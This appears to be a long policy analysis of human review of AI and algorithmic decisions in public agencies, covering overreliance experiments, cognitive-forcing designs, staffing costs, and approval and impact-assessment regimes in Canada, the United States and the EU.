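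In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, measured by whether they matched how defendants would behave if released. But the algorithm would have done worse on its own than the judge did. These results support human review in that court, but it is less clear that the court needed the algorithm.

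### Where review worked

The best-known favourable case comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Because staff did not know about the fault, researchers could see how staff responded to real errors in normal work.

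*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study that reported these events, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were using it, but they did not follow it blindly.

The likely reason is that the Allegheny staff knew things the score left out. They had the caller's account of what had happened and could look up the family's records themselves. If the score was low but the caller described a serious injury, they could tell something was wrong. The Polish job centre staff met the unemployed person but perhaps had little time to learn more. Staff in Allegheny may also have been catching the easiest kind of mistake, because a miscalculated score can look odd next to the file. It is harder to spot a correctly calculated score that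 is wrong about an unusual family, since it may fit the file perfectly.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of another child-protection tool, in which some teams saw an algorithm's score when they discussed a report and others did not. Access to the tool reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries. Notes of the discussions suggest that teams with the tool paid more attention to other features of the report, so the gain does not seem to have come from obeying the score. The trial is stronger evidence than the Allegheny study in one respect, because it measures harm to children rather than agreement with a corrected score. But it compares staff with and without the tool, so it mainly shows that the algorithm can help people. It does not show whether human review improves on the algorithm.

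### People and AI compared with either alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, but about 0.64 standard deviations better than people working without AI.

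Whether human review improves an agency's decisions therefore depends on how the agency would otherwise make them. If its staff now decide alone, giving them AI advice will probably help, but if it could lawfully let the AI decide, adding a reviewer will probably make the decisions somewhat less accurate.

The results behind the average also varied with whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The Wisconsin trial fits this pattern only in part, since the judge outperformed the algorithm but gained nothing from it. The study by Steyvers and colleagues fits better, since participants lost accuracy when they replaced a language model's answer with their own.

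The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which a reviewer lowers accuracy. Most of the experiments were also short tasks with no lasting consequences, in which participants could not phone a claimant or ask a colleague. The results probably underestimate what a well-resourced official can do, and are less informative about an official with hundreds of files waiting.

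### Green's two charges

Green makes two arguments against human review. The first is that people cannot do what the policies require. He argues that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not cover most of the disputed systems, because a human already makes the final decision in courts and child protection. People given discretion mostly override the algorithm in the wrong cases. "Meaningful" review requires officials to understand the algorithm, but explanations can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. It also requires them to consider everything relevant, but in experiments judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk once they saw a risk score.

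The favourable cases show that this charge is too broad. Child-protection staff noticed wrong scores, a judge in Wisconsin did better than the algorithm, and the army cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study seldom switched to bad advice. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result as an exception but says that the "vast majority" of the evidence points the other way. He also accepts that better design might help, for example by asking officials for their own judgement before they see the AI's.

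The successful reviewers mostly had information of their own or real skill at the task. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to a caseworker who sees only the data the algorithm has already processed. Reviewers also need enough time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying, about email providers that ban accounts, that human overseers "have many cases to review". LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's public services, asks for review to be timely, competent and meaningful.

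The other criticism is that review protects faulty systems and the people responsible for them. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff and, when critics object, reply that staff check every result. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but also described it as only a "second opinion". When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed rather than the technology. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

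The Wisconsin Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify its use.

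The success in Allegheny does not refute this criticism and may reinforce it. The county had argued that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff used their discretion. Staff did use it, which made the tool easier to defend even though it was producing wrong scores. When staff correct errors without reporting them, the managers who could fix the system may also not find out about the errors unless somebody examines the overrides.

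But Green relies on selected examples and does not measure how often blame moves from leaders to staff. The law can also hold the organization responsible. The SCHUFA ruling made the producer of the score answerable for it, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not an employee. But Uber's failing was too little human review. A company with a reviewer's name on every file would have been harder to fine, which is the loophole Green describes.

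### What review is for when the AI is more accurate

If an AI system makes fewer errors than the people who check it, improving accuracy is a weak reason for reviewing every case. Some older rules were not based on accuracy. Rijo recounts that a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, presumably regardless of how accurate the computer was.

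One such reason is that a claimant who loses her income can reasonably expect a particular person to take responsibility for the decision and explain it. But naming an official as responsible does not give that official control over the decision. An official with two minutes per file and no access to the evidence is closer to a scapegoat, and the managers who set the workload or bought the system bear more of the responsibility. Green would require them to justify the algorithm and win public approval before using it.

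A more practical reason is that a system can be accurate on average and still lack information that matters in an individual case. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims, and 20 of its 50 errors involve something missing from the records, such as a fire that destroyed a claimant's documents. A reviewer who asks about such facts and otherwise accepts the AI's answer could reduce the errors from 50 to 30, even if she would be less accurate than the AI when deciding all the claims herself.

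This would be a different job from the one most policies describe. The official would spend her time finding information the system lacks rather than judging whether its calculation seems right, and she would need permission to act on what she found. Even then, the experiments on judges and risk suggest that the score could distract her, so she might not give the fire its proper weight.

Dignity is the hardest of the three to assess. Studies cited by Green find that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones, and that being evaluated by an algorithm can feel dehumanising. Some people may want a human to consider their case even if that human is more likely to be wrong, but the extra errors may fall on other people. In the example with an 11.5% error rate, review produced 15 extra wrong decisions in every 1,000, and the people who received them may not have valued human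 attention more than a correct answer.

The kind of attention claimants get also matters. An official who approves a file without meeting the claimant shows her little more respect than an algorithm could, but a conversation in which she can explain herself may matter to her whatever the result. An agency could offer that conversation to everyone who faces a refusal, without asking staff to review every payment. The right to human intervention in Article 22 is meant to provide something similar, but the claimant usually has to request it after the decision, when the harm may have begun. Green doubts that many people have the knowledge or means to make that request.

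## Making officials think before they accept the AI's answer

An official who has to review the AI's answer may still accept it without thinking about the case, so an agency can change the order of her work or add a step she must complete before accepting the answer. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor may use a checklist, or stop to rule out an alternative diagnosis, to avoid settling on the first one that comes to mind.

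### Judging first, waiting, or asking for the answer

Under a judgement-first rule, a caseworker reads the file and records "eligible" or "not eligible" before the software shows her the AI's answer. She can then change her mind. Lighter versions make her wait for the answer or click a button to see it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three before today's language models existed. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or ask for the suggestion.

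| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making participants think before they accepted the AI's answer reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, participants' accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The AI alone would have been right 75% of the time.

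The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as having officials judge the case themselves before they see the AI's answer. The wait would add 20 minutes to a day of 40 cases, and an official could easily read her email during it instead of considering the case.

The benefit was uneven. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. People also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chooses a design by surveying its staff may pick one that does little to reduce overreliance.

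A more recent trial tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's assessment before or after they write their own. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant overall, but the doctors who saw the AI first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so a procedure that reduced its influence could do little to improve accuracy.

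Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 when the AI's answer came first. This difference was not significant either, but six of the 43 doctors in the judgement-first group had not always followed the instructions, and some had pasted in a case without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the AI-first group's.

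The trial also exposed a flaw that an agency could easily copy. The AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to borrow from them, although it was instructed not to. When such a system agrees with an official, it may only be repeating her opinion. The system should finalize its answer before it receives hers.

Order matters for summaries too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary swayed people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated the summary's influence on them. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a similar effect for numbers, which pulled people's estimates more strongly when they came before the background information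 than after it. A civil servant reporting on a public consultation could therefore spend perhaps 20 minutes reading 20 of the responses before opening the AI's summary.

The simplest way to evade a judgement-first rule is to enter "eligible" every time and wait for the AI's answer. An official could also ask another chatbot for the judgement she is supposed to make herself. This is a realistic worry, because interviewees in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) said that staff in British councils were secretly using ChatGPT, even with sensitive case notes.

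### Explanations and written reasons

An explanation may not be enough to make people check an AI's answer, though many designers hoped it would be. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted got 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

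Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but not in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

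Every wrong route in these explanations visibly crossed a wall, and few real explanations make errors so easy to see. A benefits system could come close by linking "income of £900 a month" to the payslip it came from, which a caseworker can check in seconds. If the system instead gives a fluent paragraph about why the claimant seems eligible, the caseworker may have to work through the whole file again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

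A language model's reasoning can still be useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Part of this advantage may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists reject errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time in either group.

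Another approach is to require officials to give written reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with manageable workloads and audits of a sample of agreements. The case for the rule is mainly about incentives, since agreeing is quicker and safer from blame if officials have to give reasons only when they override the AI. Writing two sentences might take two minutes per case, or 80 minutes over 40 cases, and an official in a hurry can paste in the AI's explanation. Entries would be harder to fake if they had to name one fact in the file that supports the decision and one that counts against it.

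### Counter-arguments and second opinions

Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often on these items, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

Showing alternatives can even make bad advice more persuasive. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top one was wrong, they accepted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong diagnosis shown alone. They may have taken the list as evidence that the AI had already considered everything. The comparison is imperfect because the model did not make the same mistakes in each format, but it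 is still a reason for caution about Van Rooy's suggestion that planning systems counter anchoring by offering policymakers diverse options.

The software could instead ask the official questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that a language model had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

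The study's abstract recommends the question about assumptions, and people who answered it missed fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" question. But no group differed significantly from the control group in overreliance. In an analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions question than with no question. The questions had no wrong answers, so participants could get past them without thinking very hard.

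A second official who decides from the file alone would be a more independent check, but she would spend another 10 minutes on each case, doubling the work. A second AI system would take less staff time, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and people are especially likely to follow a wrong answer when both systems give it.

### Planting known errors

An agency can test whether its caseworkers rely too much on AI by mixing closed files with known correct outcomes into their daily work and attaching wrong AI answers to some of them. Airport security staff are sometimes tested in a similar way, with images of fake weapons on their scanners. The caseworkers follow their usual procedure but know that any file might be a test. This measures overreliance directly, unlike an override rate.

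Wrong AI suggestions can make even very experienced professionals much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated AI. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which built up its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

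Reviewing one file with a planted error each day takes an official 10 minutes and gives the agency about 20 results a month. If she catches 12 of 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, a range too wide for judging individuals. If ten officials together catch 120 of 200, the agency gets a much better estimate for the office, roughly 53% to 67%.

Staff can defeat the test by learning to recognise old files or by warning one another. They may also start rejecting anything slightly odd, particularly if managers punish them for missed errors. To detect this, the agency should also plant files with correct answers and count how often staff reject them. It must also ensure that no planted decision reaches a real claimant.

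### Training staff on typical failures

Training takes little time, since one 400-minute day a year comes to less than two minutes per working day. But Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did, and in other studies automation bias persisted after training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, however, mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI.

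General warnings about bias probably add little to what an official already knows. Learning that her particular system misreads irregular earnings, and practising on 20 past cases where it did, should help her more. Unlike a delay or a form, such training gives her knowledge she can use to challenge a wrong answer. It becomes outdated when the supplier changes the model, and staff can click through an online course without reading it, so the agency should test them on cases they have not seen. British councils may have much of this training still to do, since Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described their workforce as insufficiently prepared for AI.

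### What three extra minutes cost

Suppose an official handles 40 cases a day at 10 minutes each, which takes 400 minutes. A step that adds three minutes to every case adds 120 minutes, and she does not have them. The agency has three ways to make room:

| Choice | Minutes per official | Cases per official | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff | 400 | About 31 | An office of 10 needs 13 people |
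| Accept fewer cases | 400 | About 31 | The queue grows by about 9 cases per official each day |
| Apply the step to 8 selected cases | 424 | 40 | The other 32 cases get no extra step |

If the agency chooses none of these, the official will probably take the three minutes out of the 10 she used to spend on the file, which could make matters worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it led the experts to rely more on the AI and make larger errors.

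Counting errors further strengthens the case for applying the step only to selected cases. Suppose the AI is wrong on four of the 40 daily cases, each with two possible answers, and the step reduces overreliance from 64% to 48%, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If the step is applied to every case, the official catches 0.64 more errors a day, or one for every 188 minutes of extra work. If it also leads the official to reject another 1.8% of the 36 right answers, those new errors cancel the gain.

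If the eight selected cases contain three of the four errors, the step catches 0.48 more errors for 24 minutes of work, or one every 50 minutes. Only five of the selected answers are right, so the official could wrongly reject nearly another 10% of them before those mistakes cancelled the gain.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest making officials think first only in the small share of cases where this is likely to improve the decision. The AI's own confidence is one guide to which cases those are. In Bansal and colleagues' two sets of reviews, the less confident half of the AI's answers contained seven of its eight errors. Selecting cases by confidence alone would have missed the eighth, so an agency should also include the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and a few chosen at random. Otherwise, staff might assume an answer is safe whenever they are not made to think first.

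### When the official does not know either

An official's first judgement can show her where to look, but it does not give her knowledge she lacks. Suppose each of 100 cases has two possible answers, the AI gets 10 of them wrong, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Official's accuracy on her own | Cases where she and the AI disagree | AI errors among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 8 |
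| 50% (guessing) | 50 | 5 |

The official who is right 80% of the time is less accurate than the AI and is wrong in 18 of their 26 disagreements, so she should not simply insist on her own answer. But if she phones the claimant or looks for a missing document in those 26 cases, she has a chance to correct eight of the AI's 10 errors. The official who is guessing would have to investigate 50 cases to find five errors, which is no better than picking cases at random. In practice both officials would do somewhat worse, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard.

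Judgement-first rules therefore suit officials who already know something about the case. This fits Rosbach and colleagues' finding that experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. A new caseworker with an unfamiliar claim benefits less from these rules, and would probably gain more from training or a colleague's help.

A minister facing a new epidemic may forecast no better than the guessing official. If she writes down her own forecast of hospital admissions before she sees the AI's, she may only become attached to a number she made up, since people tend to prefer their own forecasts when outcomes are unpredictable. She could more usefully record what she can know in advance, such as how much lost schooling she would accept to prevent a death, or what evidence would change her mind. None of these experiments tested such a note, but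 writing it doesn't require her to predict anything. If she has written that she would close schools only above 10,000 admissions, and the AI recommends closing them on a forecast of 9,000, she has a specific reason to ask why.

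## Approval, testing and disclosure before an agency uses AI

Forcing steps and training apply to individual officials after their agency has chosen an AI system. Other safeguards apply to the agency before it uses AI for a decision. It may have to justify its choice, test the system or publish an account of it, and someone outside the project may be able to refuse approval.

### Green's two stages of approval

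Green proposes institutional oversight to replace rules that merely require a human to review each decision. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would write a report justifying the choice and giving evidence that any planned human review works. The public or an elected body would then examine the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval.

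The report begins with whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because he considers them unjust even if the algorithm becomes more accurate. For other uses, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgement about individual circumstances that no rule can settle in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and its code and training data are open to inspection. The standard is higher when a mistake could do more harm.

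| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Green's scheme was written mainly for decisions about individuals and fits epidemics awkwardly. A lockdown decision requires a lot of discretion, and nobody can test a system on many lockdowns, so under it, ministers would have to decide without AI. Tretter thinks giving up such systems would be irresponsible. But Green accepts algorithms for pure prediction and objects to them where a decision requires weighing a prediction against other goals, so a minister might use a well-tested forecast of hospital admissions and ignore the system's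 recommendation on whether to lock down.

Green would also require an agency to show that people and the algorithm can work together, if they are meant to. The agency would run experiments before launch, first with members of the public, whom researchers can recruit quickly online, and then with the practitioners who would use the tool. It would adopt the tool only if it improved their decisions and they could do the checking expected of them. Green would presume that human review does not work until an agency proves otherwise. In 2022 he found no policy that required such a test.

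Green bases the approval stage on existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. They publish reports on the technology's planned uses and effects, and the council decides after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead use notice and comment, the American procedure for making regulations. The agency publishes its proposal, collects comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and courts often check that the agency took the comments seriously. This procedure is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the final decision.

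Approval also changes who is held responsible when an AI tool fails. The dispute would be over whether the agency's leaders should have adopted the tool, rather than whether a caseworker should have caught its mistake.

### Delay, cost, expertise and politics

Requiring approval delays the benefits of good systems. Suppose an office decides 5,000 claims a month and gets 10% of them wrong. A good AI system would cut the error rate to 8%, preventing 100 errors a month, and a bad one would raise it to 11.5%, adding 75. Delaying a good system for a six-month review would allow 600 errors that the system would have prevented. Stopping a bad system that would otherwise run for three years before anyone noticed would prevent 2,700. The review is worthwhile if more than about 18% of proposed systems are bad, assuming that it catches them all. If the office would have noticed the problem after a year,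 more than 40% would have to be bad. Approval is thus most valuable in agencies that are slow to detect their own mistakes. Green limits the delay by requiring approval only when the stakes are high enough.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. The title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, gives the view of an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. A department that cannot staff the review of decisions will probably struggle to staff experiments too. But the official's remark also supports Green's case, because if an agency cannot afford to operate a safeguard, its leaders should have to admit that before launch.

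The people who judge a system may also lack relevant knowledge. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written for Australia, points out that ethics panels usually don't include anyone the system affects. A claimant on the panel might know, for example, that people with irregular earnings often cannot supply a document the system expects. Andrews also points out that different panels reach inconsistent results without measurable minimum standards.

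A one-off approval can also go out of date when the model changes. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that institutions review incidents, near misses and model updates every three or six months, and agree in advance on what would trigger stricter controls or suspension. Xavier has not tested this framework. In a simple version, approval would lapse whenever the supplier replaced the model.

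Politics can lead a council to reject a useful tool because of a scandal elsewhere, or to accept a harmful one because the people it would investigate have few votes. Councillors who do not understand the report may defer to the agency's experts, which would leave the public in the passive role that worries Tretter. Green replies that agencies and companies often ignore public concerns unless the public has real authority. His example is the European Commission's draft AI Act, which permitted most of the uses that 62 civil society groups wanted to ban. However, an elected parliament then amended and passed the Act without banning everything on the groups' list, so democratic approval does not guarantee the bans that Green wants.

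### Canada's impact score

Canadian federal departments must assess any automated system that they use to make or support decisions about their clients, the people and businesses they serve. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. A forecast that informs a minister's choice of policy seems to fall outside the rule because it does not concern a particular client. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI governance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

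The department completes a questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV up to 100%.

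Suppose a department assesses a system that scores disability claims:

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 94 | 169 |

The total is 55.6% of the maximum, which puts the system at level III. If the department has earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15% of the total. That leaves 79.9 points, or 47.3% of the maximum, and the system drops to level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at level III.

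That one point can change who makes the decisions. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025, requires a human to make the final decision at level III and the head of the department to approve the system. Level II requires neither. A level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that every project at level II or above needs a review by outside experts. Level I requires very little. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a claims-processing system, based on an older version of the form, gave a score of 30 and level I, so the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify claimants.

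The Secretariat also tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. For the risk questions, this gives unknown risks the lowest score. If not knowing the answers to some data questions took 10 points off the score in the example, the total would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would reach level II without any credit for mitigation. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until the department finds out.

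### "High-impact" AI in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the rules for American federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. An agency may not drop the label merely because a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that the label applies to AI used for some listed purposes, such as diagnosing patients, and an official who disagrees must give written notice to the agency's chief AI officer.

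For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before launch and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system's performance and any harm it does
- train and assess the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

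Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But OMB also wants the chief AI officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the official who can exempt a system from the rules is also responsible for promoting AI.

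Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how they responded.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Withdrew AI | Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to development. The State Department retired one that it had been piloting. |
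| Changed the label | The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same for two Copilot assistants. |
| Had not finished | NASA had not completed the independent review of its only high-impact use. |
| Posted no update | Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

The Labor Department also told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, but did not say how many. These withdrawals are the best available evidence that assessment rules can stop a system, but that evidence is fairly weak. An agency may have retired a tool because it was obsolete, and a tool that returns to development can be relaunched. By comparison, Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses running.

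Changing a system's label can remove all seven requirements at once, just as withdrawing the system would. This may explain why FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool that was not high-impact. The new label may be correct, as it probably is for a general office assistant like Copilot, but the public often cannot tell. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced 272 uses that had the highest risk labels in 2024 and found that 44 had lost them by 2025. Of these, 28 moved straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and 18 had none. Another group of uses did need a written justification, and the Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in that group, repeating the official definition. The department also listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners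 will reoffend, as high-impact in one office and not in another.

Agencies were still having trouble classifying their AI uses later in 2026. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general called for better classification in September. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a finding that the tax agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not subject to the stricter rules. This is surprising, because access to employment is among the effects that OMB lists. The advice makes sense only if the AI's evaluation is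 not a principal basis for hiring, which depends on how much recruiters rely on it.

### The European Union's rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess how most high-risk AI systems may affect fundamental rights before first using them. The body must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system could harm and in what way, and how people will oversee it. It must also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the national authority that supervises the AI market, but does not need its approval.

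Public bodies do not have to do this yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses it lists, which include decisions on welfare benefits and asylum. Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until 2 August 2030. It will therefore be some time before anyone knows whether these assessments stop or change any system.

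### Registers and inventories

Many governments publish lists of the AI they use, because outsiders cannot question a system they don't know exists. The American inventory had about five times as many entries in 2025 as in 2023. But Das and colleagues cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

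Inventory entries often give the least detail on matters related to overreliance. In the 2025 inventory, agencies reported established training for operating staff for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, and they left the question about potential impacts blank for about 45%. Nearly all of those blanks came from Veterans Affairs, which has since filled in its compliance fields, so the current figures may be better. The 2024 inventory also included a question about whether each system could act without direct human involvement, but the 2025 inventory dropped it.

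Each new release replaces the last, so changes are hard to follow. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. A year later it left the same questions blank. About 700 of the 2025 entries have no identifying number, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies drop a retired system after reporting it once. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a record of earlier versions and a reason for every change of label.

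Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Progress on AI in government* describes it as an early version, which officials assembled from existing sources such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in the register and found that 86% were for internal use. They also found that the register mostly leaves out how officials use their discretion, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain output. Citizens therefore usually cannot tell from it whether anyone ever disagrees with a system.

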